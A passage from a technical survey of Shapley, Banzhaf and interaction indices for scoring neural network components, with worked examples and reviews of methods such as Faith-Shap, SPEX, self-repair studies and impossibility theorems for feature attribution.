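Similar indices exist for sets of three or more components, but the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of components. Pairs alone number 120 for 16 components, 10,296 for the 144 heads of XLM-R, and about 148 million for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3.

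### Faith-Shap

Adding pairwise indices to the single scores doesn't predict v well. In the game with a, b and c, the Shapley values sum to 1 and the pairwise Shapley indices sum to 1/2, for a total of 1.5, but the intact network's value is 1.

Faith-Shap, which Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar published in 2023, avoids this by adding terms for larger sets to the weighted least-squares fit that gives the Shapley value. The user chooses the maximum size of these sets. As before, the formula must exactly match the values of the empty coalition and the intact network.

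Adding terms for pairs to the formula for the game with a, b and c gives coefficients of 1/6 for each component, 1/2 for {a, b} and {a, c}, and −1/2 for {b, c}. This formula is wrong by 1/6 on each of the six coalitions other than the empty one and the intact network. The ordinary Shapley values are wrong by as much as 2/3, because they predict 2/3 for a alone when the true value is 0. If all eight coalitions are weighted equally instead, the best pairwise formula is wrong by 1/8 on every one, including the intact network.

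In the Faith-Shap formula, component a has the same single term as b and c, although its Shapley value is four times as large. Its importance appears instead in the terms for pairs that include a. Single terms are therefore not comparable between formulas that allow different sizes of interaction.

### The share of variance that a sum misses

How much single scores leave out depends on how far a real network is from additive. Ma and colleagues measured this for SAE features, using the game described earlier, whose players are the 16 most active features at one layer and word position. They define the SAE additivity residual as

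SAR₁ = (mean squared error of the best first-order formula) / (variance of the readout)

Both quantities are computed over coalitions that include each feature independently with probability 1/2. A residual of 0.05 means that the best sum of separate feature effects accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the readout.

The slopes of this best formula are the Banzhaf values, although the paper doesn't call them that, because this is the least-squares fit with equal weights for all coalitions described earlier. The same coding, with zᵢ equal to +1/2 when component i is on and −1/2 when it is off, extends to pairs: the coefficient of zᵢzⱼ is the pair's Banzhaf interaction, Iᵢⱼ. Under coin tossing, these variables and all their products are uncorrelated, so the variance of v splits into separate parts. Since zᵢ has variance 1/4 and zᵢzⱼ has variance 1/16,

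variance of v = Σ βᵢ²/4 + Σ Iᵢⱼ²/16 + (terms for sets of three or more)

SAR₁ is the sum of all terms after the first sum, divided by the total. In the game with a, b and c, the single components contribute 11/64, the pairs 3/64 and the full set 1/64. SAR₁ is therefore 4/15, or about 0.27, and adding pairs to the formula reduces the residual to 1/15. The residuals of the four two-component games in the opening table are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1.

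The residual has to be computed from the measured coalitions, not from the scores alone, because changing the interactions changes the variance but not the Banzhaf values. Someone who estimates Banzhaf values by regression can hold out some of the sampled coalitions and check how well the scores predict them.

This way of splitting the variance fails under the Shapley kernel, because the kernel gives more weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. If one component is on, each of the others probably is too. In a game of 16 components, sampling coalitions in proportion to the kernel gives any two components a correlation of about 0.4. If two components each add 1 to the readout, regardless of which others are on, each has a variance of 0.25, but together they have a variance of 0.7. The extra 0.2 comes from their correlation and belongs to neither one alone. If one adds 1 and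 the other subtracts 1, their combined variance is only 0.3, less than the 0.5 their separate variances add up to. First-order and pairwise terms can overlap in the same way. The error of the best first-order formula under these weights can still be computed, but it no longer equals a sum of separate contributions from the interactions.

### How additive SAE features are

Ma and colleagues tested three main models on six behaviours: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, comparing two numbers, and the name-completion task used to study the GPT-2 circuit. For each prompt they sampled 384 coalitions, fitted the formulas on 256 and tested them on the other 128. The table gives the range of median residuals across behaviours. The main-layer figures cover all six behaviours, with 1,000 prompts per behaviour, and the early-layer figures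 cover three or four of them.

| Model | Main layer | Median residuals | Earliest layer tested | Median residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 22 | 0.021–0.053 | 9 | 0.11–0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | 0.015–0.055 | 8 | 0.13–0.27 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21 | 0.031–0.082 | 8 | 0.20–0.32 |

At the main layers, a sum of separate effects therefore describes these games well. The residuals are larger at the early layers, probably in part because an early change passes through more of the network before reaching the output. Across three behaviours in each model, the residual fell from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine cases. The exception was copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26.

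Adding terms for the 120 pairs improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual readouts rose from 0.978 to 0.996. In about 9 per cent of coalitions, the first-order formula was wrong about whether removing the missing features had raised or lowered the readout. Adding the pairs reduced this to about 5 per cent. Replacing the pairs with 120 randomly chosen sets of three gave worse predictions in every combination, so the extra coefficients alone don't explain the improvement.

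The pairwise formula is probably more accurate than its measured residual suggests. Its 137 coefficients were estimated from only 256 coalitions, which should roughly double its error on new coalitions. Consistent with this, the reported residuals fell by about 17 per cent when the number of coalitions used for fitting rose from 224 to 256. The first-order formula is much less affected because it has only 17 coefficients.

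A small residual doesn't rule out redundancy among the weaker features. Suppose one or both of two features add 1 point in total, and a third always adds 10. The third feature accounts for so much of the variance that SAR₁ is only 0.0025, even though the first two each have a leave-one-out effect of zero. The residual also depends on the number of features in the game. For number comparison in Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20, so the figures for 16 features may not hold for games with hundreds.

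A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that features are additive. Across six SAEs trained for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, prompts with larger additivity residuals tended to have more errors in the predicted direction of change, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. The SAE's reconstruction error was almost no help in predicting these errors, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01.

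### The rotation test

The basis example showed that rotating the directions in a game can change how many of them matter. To test whether SAE features are a better choice than other directions, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same subspace and add up to the same total. The average squared size of the change to the activation also stays the same, so a difference in the residual can't come from removing more of the activation.

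The SAE features had a lower median residual in all 18 combinations, but by very different amounts:

| Model and behaviour | SAE features | Rotated directions | Prompts where SAE features did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, pronouns | 0.024 | 0.141 | 98% |
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 | 100% |
| Llama, number comparison | 0.063 | 0.178 | 100% |
| Gemma, name completion | 0.021 | 0.024 | 66% |
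| Mistral, number comparison | 0.065 | 0.066 | 54% |

The last row is close to a tie, since directions no better than the rotated ones would win on about half the prompts. Over all 18 combinations, though, there is strong evidence that SAE features interact less than random mixtures. Random mixtures are a fairly weak baseline, because each one blends parts of up to 16 features. The test doesn't compare SAE features with neurons or with directions learned by another method.

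### Combining steering directions

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. People often choose steering directions one at a time and then use several together, so it matters whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and measured 1,024 combinations. The empty coalition is the unmodified model, and the readout is accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam.

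The first-order residual was 0.64, so a sum of separate effects explained only about a third of the variance. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.587. Adding terms for pairs raised the correlation to 0.779 and lowered the residual to 0.39, which still left more than a third of the variance unexplained.

The residual is much larger than for features already present in an activation, but the experiment doesn't separate the possible causes. Directions at later layers act on activations that earlier directions have already altered. The experiment also measured accuracy, which changes only when the model switches to another answer, whereas the other readouts were logits or logit differences.

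Results also varied by subject. Including pairs raised the rank correlation for chemistry from 0.32 to 0.71 but lowered it in 4 of the 14 subjects, most in law, where it fell from 0.51 to 0.42. With only 100 questions per subject, this may be overfitting. A pairwise formula needs to be tested on new coalitions before anyone uses it to choose a combination.

### Scoring a group

Researchers often want a score for a group, such as all the SAE features related to one topic. They can add up the members' scores, but switching the group on and off as a single component can give a different Shapley value, as it did for the substitutes b and c.

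Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, try to explain this conflict. They define a group's score by giving it its members' equal shares of every dividend whose set contains the whole group:

φ(S) = Σ (|S| / |T|) · D(T), summed over all T that contain S

The sum of the group members' Shapley values also includes their shares of dividends from sets that contain only some of the group. Zheng and colleagues trace the conflict to these partial overlaps.

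That is true for the score they define, but it doesn't fully explain what happens when components are merged. Suppose the output is 1 only when a, b and c are all on, and 0 otherwise. The only nonzero dividend belongs to the full set, so none includes just one of b and c. Yet the Shapley values of b and c add up to 2/3, while the merged component gets 1/2, because the output is now split equally between two components instead of three.

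Their definition can also give strange results for substitutes. In the earlier game, where a is essential and b and c are substitutes, the only dividend that covers both b and c is −1, so their group score is −2/3, even though removing both eliminates the output.

To describe substitutes better, the method also allows "or" interactions, whose effect appears when at least one member is on. The group score then depends on how the analyst describes the game. If either a or b is enough to produce an output of 1, ordinary dividends give the pair a score of −1, while a single "or" interaction gives it +1. Both descriptions match the output for every coalition exactly, and both give a and b Shapley values of 1/2. Zheng and colleagues look for the description whose interactions have the smallest total size.

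A more promising use of the method is to check whether a proposed group acts as a unit. One measure of this is the share of the members' total interaction strength that comes from interactions covering the whole group. In networks trained on functions with known interactions, it averaged 0.95 for groups that always acted together and 0.01 for groups that never did. For a BERT model judging film reviews, it was 0.74 for the phrase "mesmerizing performances" and 0.43 for "rivaling blair", which cuts off part of the name "Blair Witch". The players in the BERT game were words, but the same calculation could test a group of heads or features if the game has few enough players.

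If the question is what happens when a group is removed, it is safer to make the group one component and score it directly.

### The objection to efficiency

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that requiring scores to add up to the total undervalues components that overlap. They rewrite the Shapley value as

φᵢ = v({i}) − v(∅) + Σ w(T) · Δᵢⱼ(T)

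The sum runs over every other component j and every coalition T that contains neither i nor j. The weight w(T) is the ordinary Shapley weight for a coalition of that size. A component's score is therefore its value alone, adjusted up or down for its interactions. When either a or b is enough, each has a value of 1 alone and loses half a point for the overlap.

Chang and colleagues prove that all interactions are non-negative if and only if the game is convex, meaning that a player never contributes less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. In a convex game, players have good reason to form the grand coalition and divide its value. Games defined on neural networks generally aren't convex, because components duplicate each other and outputs saturate.

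Their main example has eight components, and its value is

v = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

where each x is 1 if the component is on and 0 if it is off. Component 8 can produce 7 points alone and component 4 only 4, but their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25. Component 8 scores lower because three others can supply 6 of its 7 points. The authors consider this ranking counterintuitive and propose a rule called Aggregated Positive Interactions, which uses the same formula but sets every negative interaction to zero. It gives component 8 a score of 7 and component 4 a score of 4.

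Banzhaf values need not add up to the total, yet they rank the two components in the same order, with 1.75 for component 8 and 3.125 for component 4, so the example doesn't show that efficiency causes this ranking. Any average of marginal contributions gives a component less credit when substitutes are often present. In this game the new rule returns what each component achieves alone, because no interaction is positive. That measures what a component could do without its substitutes, which is reasonable to want, but a researcher deciding what to prune needs to know that the substitutes exist.

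Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule gives up efficiency in non-convex games. In their example, the new scores add up to 32, while the intact network's value is 11. The rule also loses linearity. Suppose both a and b are needed on one prompt, and either is enough on another. The rule gives each component 1/2 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, an average of 3/4. Averaging the readout over the two prompts before scoring makes the effects additive, and each component then gets 1/2.

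Discarding negative interactions can also hide harmful components. Suppose head a adds 1 point, and head b has no effect alone but cancels a's effect when both are present. Head b has a Shapley value of −1/2 but a score of 0 under the new rule. Someone looking for heads to remove, as Held and Yang did in XLM-R, would miss head b if they used the new score. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that negative interactions need careful handling when a fall in the output is meaningful.

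Their experiments score image patches and words instead of internal components. They added patches in order of score until an image classifier's output was nearly the same as for the full image. The new rule needed 203 of 400 patches on average, compared with 272 for KernelSHAP and 282 for sampled Shapley values. This result supports using the rule to find a small sufficient set of inputs, but it doesn't show how much each input in the set contributes.

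### Finding interactions among many components

A formula with a term for every possible interaction soon becomes too large to fit. With 100 components there are about 75 million sets of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them by assuming that only a few interactions matter. In one example, the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately gave positive scores to "never" and "fails", but the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

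SPEX looks for large Fourier coefficients, which are the coefficients of v when "on" and "off" are coded as −1 and +1. The coefficient F(T) of a set T is its Banzhaf interaction multiplied by (−1/2)^|T|. Finding a few large coefficients is therefore the same as finding a few terms that account for most of the variance under coin tossing. The method works in several steps:

1. Measure v on a carefully chosen collection of coalitions. This sorts the unknown coefficients into bins and gives only the total of each bin. If large coefficients are rare, many bins contain just one.
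2. Repeat the measurements with certain components switched to the opposite state in every coalition. Flipping a single component reverses the sign of F(T) if that component is in T and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so the pattern of sign changes identifies T.
3. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other bins they fall into, which may leave a single large coefficient in some of those bins. Repeat until no more can be found.

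SPEX chooses combinations of components to flip using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. The number of flips then grows with the logarithm of the number of components, whereas flipping components one at a time would need a separate set of measurements for each.

Kang and colleagues used the method on inputs with up to about 1,000 words or sentences, where it reproduced a language model's outputs up to 20 per cent better than single scores did. In one text of 128 sentences, its most important three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. The method can fail if the important interactions aren't sparse, and it needs about 20,000 forward passes for 100 players.

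Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this number by about a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They found that when a set has a large interaction, some of its subsets usually do too. In two tasks, on average more than 80 per cent of the sets formed by dropping one member from an important interaction were also important. Decision trees are good at learning this structure because they build up combinations one split at a time.

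ProxySPEX therefore measures v on random coalitions, fits a series of small trees to the results, and computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees. These can be converted into Shapley values, Banzhaf values or any of the interaction indices. (The paper's conversion table gives the Banzhaf interaction as −2F(T) for sets of every size, but this is right only for single components. For a pair it should be 4F(T).)

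The trees do worse when a higher-order interaction appears without lower-order ones. The simplest case is the game in which two neurons must match. Neither neuron has an average effect on its own that could guide the first split. SPEX doesn't depend on lower-order interactions, so it could still find the pair.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set up separate games for layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32, each with 96 heads. They turned heads off by setting their outputs to zero and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to remove and tested the pruned model on new questions. This model was more accurate than models pruned with a first-order formula or with the best of 5,000 random selections. Since both formulas came from measured coalitions of the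 same heads, this is fairly direct evidence that interactions among heads matter for pruning.

Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variance in the later groups of layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. SAE features usually showed the opposite trend, with their effects becoming more additive with depth. The two results needn't conflict, because the experiments used different components, replacements and readouts. Measuring accuracy can make separate effects look like substitutes or complements, so repeating the head experiment with a logit difference would help show how much of the interaction comes from the heads themselves. Each game also covered only three neighbouring layers, so none could detect a head in layer 2 that substitutes for one in layer 31.

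## When a score can be read as a causal effect

Ablation is an intervention, because the experimenter sets a component's activation regardless of what the rest of the network would have produced. Each marginal contribution is therefore the causal effect of one component in one coalition, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values are averages of such effects. People make mistakes when they read the average as the effect in one particular coalition, usually the intact network.

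### The experiment behind each index

Estimating Banzhaf values by sample reuse amounts to a randomised trial in which component i is the treatment. The experimenter tosses a fair coin for each component to set it on or off, then compares the average readout when i is on with the average when i is off. The coin tosses make i's state independent of the other components' states, so any difference beyond chance is caused by i.

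A factorial experiment tests every combination of several on-off factors. A farmer might test fertiliser, irrigation and a pesticide on eight plots, one for each combination. The main effect of the fertiliser is the average yield of the four plots with it minus the average yield of the four without it. If the factors are a network's components and the yield is the readout, a component's main effect is its Banzhaf value. This average may not match the effect on any actual plot. If fertiliser adds 10 sacks to irrigated plots and nothing to dry ones, its main effect is 5 sacks.

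In each round, the experimenter draws a probability p uniformly from 0 to 1, turns each component other than i on independently with probability p, and measures the readout with i off and again with i on. The Shapley value of i is the average change in the readout from turning i on.

Here, every round needs to measure the readout both with i on and with i off. If i were instead switched on with probability p, like the other components, the rounds with i on would tend to have a higher p, and so more of the other components on. In a network of ten components that each add 1 point independently, the average readout would then be 4 points higher with i on than with i off, although i adds only 1. The shared probability confounds the comparison, as age would in a drug trial that gave the drug mostly to young people.

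Both readings require v to come from interventions on the model being explained, so they don't apply to attention flow, which is calculated from attention weights, or to ConceptSHAP, which inserts a second trained network. The effect always depends on the chosen replacement, prompts and readout.

A network can run the same prompt under any coalition, so measuring the effect of removing one head from the intact network takes one extra forward pass. A medical trial has to rely on averages because no patient can both take a drug and go without it.

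### The same score in databases

Database researchers arrived at the same quantity by asking how much each stored fact, called a tuple, contributes to a query's answer. *Quantifying Causal Effects on Query Answering in Databases* (Salimi, Bertossi and colleagues, 2016) defines a tuple's causal effect as the expected answer after inserting it minus the expected answer after deleting it, with every other tuple present or absent at random. The paper writes these interventions in Judea Pearl's causal notation, where do(X = 1) means forcing X to be 1 rather than observing that it is 1. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) proves that this causal effect is the Banzhaf value. Users can also declare some tuples fixed, like the parts of a network that stay on in every coalition.

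In one example, a query checks whether any route leads from point a to point b. Of the six links in the database, one goes straight from a to b, two form a two-step route, and three form a three-step route.

| Each link in the | Leave-one-out effect | Causal responsibility | Shapley value | Causal effect (Banzhaf value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct route | 0 | 1/3 | 0.583 | 0.656 |
| two-step route | 0 | 1/3 | 0.133 | 0.219 |
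| three-step route | 0 | 1/3 | 0.050 | 0.094 |

A tuple's causal responsibility, an older measure, is 1/(1 + m), where m is the smallest number of other tuples that must be deleted before that tuple becomes decisive. Every link here needs two deletions, one from each of the other routes, so all six tie. Salimi and colleagues think the direct link should rank higher, and their measure ranks it first. Responsibility is still useful for a neural network, because it reflects how many substitutes must be removed before removing a component has a visible effect.

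### Removing components from the intact network

A component's score can wrongly predict whether removing it will raise or lower the readout. Suppose the readout is 0 with components i and j both off, 3 with only i on, 4 with only j on, and 3 with both on. Component i adds 3 points when j is off and subtracts 1 when j is on, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 1. But removing i from the intact network raises the readout from 3 to 4. Both results are causal, but the score averages i's effect with j off and with j on, while removal from the intact network measures it only with j on.

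Adding up scores doesn't give the effect of removing several components together, either. In the earlier game with one essential component a and two substitutes b and c, removing both b and c lowers the output from 1 to 0. Their Shapley values add up to 1/3 and their Banzhaf values to 1/2. The Banzhaf total equals the average effect of switching b and c together when a is on half the time. In the intact network a is always on, so the effect is twice as large.

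Adding up Shapley values can also overstate the effect of removing several components together. If ten copies of a component can each produce the output alone, removing nine of them doesn't change the output, although their Shapley values add up to 0.9. Naudot and colleagues define a leave-one-out effect for a set X, v(N) − v(N∖X), which directly measures the effect of removing everything in X together. It takes two forward passes per prompt, however many components X contains.

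Adding scores is safe if the game is additive or nearly additive. A small additivity residual, like those Ma and colleagues measured for SAE features in later layers, supports adding Banzhaf values for typical random coalitions. The sum can still be wrong for a particular set, because the average error over coalitions can be small even when a few of them have large errors.

### What a score of zero means

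If an output appears only when exactly one of two components is on, both components have Shapley and Banzhaf values of 0, even though changing either one always changes the output. The same is true of the earlier game in which two components must match.

*Null importance* (2026) uses a stricter definition of no causal effect, which requires the whole distribution of the output to stay the same whatever value an intervention gives the variable. A component can fail this test even if its effects of +1 and −1 on different prompts average to zero, because switching it on spreads out the readouts.

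Even this definition can miss an effect that depends on another component. In the exactly-one game, if a coin toss decides whether the second component is on, the output appears in half of the runs whether the first component is on or off. Because the two distributions are identical, the first component has no effect under this definition. The effect appears only when the experimenter holds the second component fixed.

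Positive and negative marginal contributions can cancel, so evidence that a component has no effect has to come from the individual contributions. An experimenter can report their average absolute size, as Kulynych and Troncoso's index did for a yes-or-no output, or the largest absolute size found. In games where switching a component on never lowers the value, the contributions can't cancel, and a score of exactly zero means the component has no effect in any coalition. Salimi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for database queries where adding a tuple never removes an answer. The result doesn't carry over to neural networks in general, because switching on an attention head or filter can lower the value.

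### Copies of a component

Redundancy makes all three scores small, but at different rates. Suppose an output appears when at least one of k interchangeable components is on. A component then changes the output only if it joins a coalition that contains none of the other k − 1. It comes first among the k in 1/k of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/k. The other k − 1 are all off in one out of 2ᵏ⁻¹ coalitions, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. Livshits and colleagues give the example of a query that any one of four facts can satisfy, where each fact has a causal effect of 1/8.

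| Number of copies | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Sum of Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| k | 0 | 1/k | 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ | k/2ᵏ⁻¹ |

Removing every copy lowers the output by 1 in each row. With ten copies, a separate component that always adds 0.05 would rank above each copy under the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out, but below each copy under the Shapley value. A low score therefore doesn't show that a component is unimportant, because it could be one of many copies of something essential.

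### Backup heads and self-repair

The copies in a language model need not all be active at once. A backup head is an attention head that performs part of another head's function when that other head is removed. Researchers call the general phenomenon self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports self-repair between whole layers. When the experimenters ablated one attention layer by replacing its activations with some from other prompts, another layer compensated. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, so it doesn't depend on training a network with parts missing. Most ablations affected only a few later layers. The study also found that late MLP layers push down the score of the most likely next word. This could look like self-repair even if no layer acts as a backup, because when an ablation lowers that word's score, the late layers may push it down less.

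*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared two quantities for individual heads in Pythia-1B, a small language model, on a million tokens of its training data. The first is the direct effect, which is what the head's output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. The second is the change in that logit after resampling the head. If a head adds 2 points directly but resampling it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up 1.5 points.

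The study averaged this difference over the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, to capture the head's main role. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete, so removing these heads still caused a small but noticeable change. Leave-one-out scores for such heads will therefore usually underestimate their direct contributions, but will not necessarily be zero.

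Suppose head A adds 4 points, and head B adds 3 only when A is off. Leave-one-out understates A's contribution because B compensates when A is removed. Shapley and Banzhaf values recover some of that missing contribution, but they also give credit to B, which adds nothing while A is on.

| Head | Direct effect in the intact network | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley and Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|
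| A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

B's score of 1.5 is an average over runs with A on, where B adds nothing, and runs with A off, where B adds 3. B did nothing in the run that produced the model's answer, so the score doesn't mean that B supplied 1.5 points of it. If B could make up all 4 points, both heads would score 2, just as two working copies would. Ablation alone doesn't distinguish an idle backup from a working copy, but measuring direct effects in the intact network does.

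### Intervening on features or conditioning on them

Most published criticism of Shapley scores concerns input features. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The conditional version draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones, while the interventional version draws them from a distribution that ignores the known ones. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between them a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

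As in the earlier diabetes example, the conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. This can help an auditor who suspects that a model discriminates through a proxy. But the scores then depend on which redundant features are included. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two independent binary features, A and B, are both 1, and each is 1 half the time. For an input with both equal to 1, the prediction is 3/4 above average, and A and B get 3/8 each. Adding a third feature, C, that always equals B leaves the predictions unchanged, but A's score rises to 5/12 and B and C get 1/6 each. Together, B and C get 1/3, less than the 3/8 that B got alone.

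Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional distribution is the right one for dropping a feature, because dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input. By their argument, the original theory behind SHAP was based on the wrong distribution, the conditional one. Parts of the SHAP software avoided this error because they used the interventional distribution as an approximation to the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues complain that other researchers then tried to "improve" the approximation.

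*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) takes a similar view when the aim is to explain the model itself. In its loan example, changing applicants' features in the order of their interventional scores lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional scores. For a linear model, though, the interventional score is exactly the change in the prediction from moving one feature to its average, so a test that moves features one at a time was bound to favour it.

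Ablating internal components intervenes on the model, so Janzing and colleagues' argument supports reading the resulting scores as causal effects. The problem with conditional distributions arises when attributing outputs to inputs, and would arise for components only if someone estimated the value function v from recorded activations instead of running ablations.

The interventional version has its own problem, and this one does carry over to components. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the other two. Changing the third alone creates an input that could never occur, and the model's output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave fairly on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

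Letting the active components of a network recompute their activations removes one source of impossible combinations, because later activations stay consistent with the signals they receive. But components in a heavily ablated network still receive unfamiliar signals, so the effects measured there are weaker evidence about the intact network.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can infer from a score how the model behaves near a given input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, or whether the output depends on that feature at all. Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions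 of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a statistical test between two kinds of model, such as those that increase near the input and those that decrease there. A good test should identify both kinds reliably, whereas random guessing can identify one kind more often only by identifying the other less often. They prove that, for a sufficiently rich class of models, no test based only on complete and linear scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

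When a model has only one input, completeness requires the score to equal the difference between the outputs at the baseline and at the input, so the score doesn't show how the output would respond to a small change from the input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One model outputs x. Another rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs change by 1 between the baseline and the input, so both models get a score of 1. Yet raising x slightly above 1 would raise the first model's output and, if the second model's output continues to fall, lower the second's.

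The theorems assume that the feature can vary continuously around the input, with part of the baseline outside that range, and that the class of models includes enough piecewise linear functions. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most methods describe linear models correctly. The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't imply that scores are useless for every trained network. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average over models and on eight standard datasets.

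The theorems don't formally cover Banzhaf values, because these don't always add up to the total. But the same example still applies, since the Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal when there is only one player.

The result carries over to components when the question is about changing an activation by degrees, as in steering. A high on-off score for a direction doesn't show that strengthening it slightly will raise the readout. For an infinitesimal change, the gradient gives the effect exactly. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values, which is easy to do with a component's activation. The theorems don't apply directly to a game in which components are only on or off, because they need a feature with more than a few possible values. Even in such games, scores don't determine leave-one-out effects, since the two-component games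 compared earlier have the same scores but different leave-one-out effects.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that linear attributions can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, whereas the impossibility result from Bilodeau and colleagues relies on models with many bends. As a remedy, *Sum-of-Parts* proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features. This supports scoring groups of heads or SAE features as units when their members act together, although the proof covers only input features.

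### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact SHAP scores can rank features wrongly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction regardless of the other features' values. They show that a relevant feature can score zero and an irrelevant one can score more than a relevant one, and that both can happen in the same example. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends this to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

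Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a small regression tree with two binary features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input in the last row, fixing feature 1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, and feature 2 then makes no difference. Yet the SHAP score is 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2. Learning that feature 1 is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if nothing else is known, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if feature 2 is already known. The two effects cancel. (The paper treats a change of up to and including 0.5 as no change, which would make feature 2 relevant as well. The example works with any slightly smaller tolerance.)

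The critics have changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed, and suggests that the cause is counting sets of features that should be excluded. Létoffé and colleagues instead blame the value function and keep the Shapley value. In one of their replacements, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees a similar output, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. Adding a feature never lowers v, so contributions can't cancel, and a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

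Checking the guarantee takes a lot of computation, so they also tested a faster method, which runs the ordinary SHAP software on a function that returns only whether the output stays similar. On six small decision trees from the earlier criticism, with 112 inputs in all, ordinary SHAP scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases. The modified version produced no such cases, but it has no general guarantee.

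*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) refines the corrected scores by giving partial credit to sets of features that don't guarantee the prediction. The method lists the minimal sets of features that must change to alter the prediction, and counts the altered inputs that each set makes possible. Fixing any one member of a set rules out all of that set's altered inputs, so the members are perfect substitutes. A set with k members and weight w gives each member w/k under the Shapley version and w/2ᵏ⁻¹ under the Banzhaf version, before division by the number of sets. The fractions are the same for k copies of a component.

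In their example with three features, the sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} have weights 1, 4 and 2. Both versions give features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 5/6, 1/2 and 1. A feature's score is positive if the feature is relevant and zero otherwise. The scores can be slow to compute because the number of sets can grow exponentially. For boosted trees on one dataset of vehicles, the new scores took several hundred thousand times as long to compute as SHAP scores, even with weights estimated by sampling.

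The cancellation in these examples can also occur among components, as in the exactly-one game. But "irrelevant" here means that a feature isn't needed to guarantee this prediction, which is different from having no causal effect. In the tree, changing feature 2 has a large effect whenever feature 1 is 0. Shapley values include that effect because some coalitions leave feature 1 out. Whether they should include it depends on whether the question is about one guaranteed outcome or average effects.

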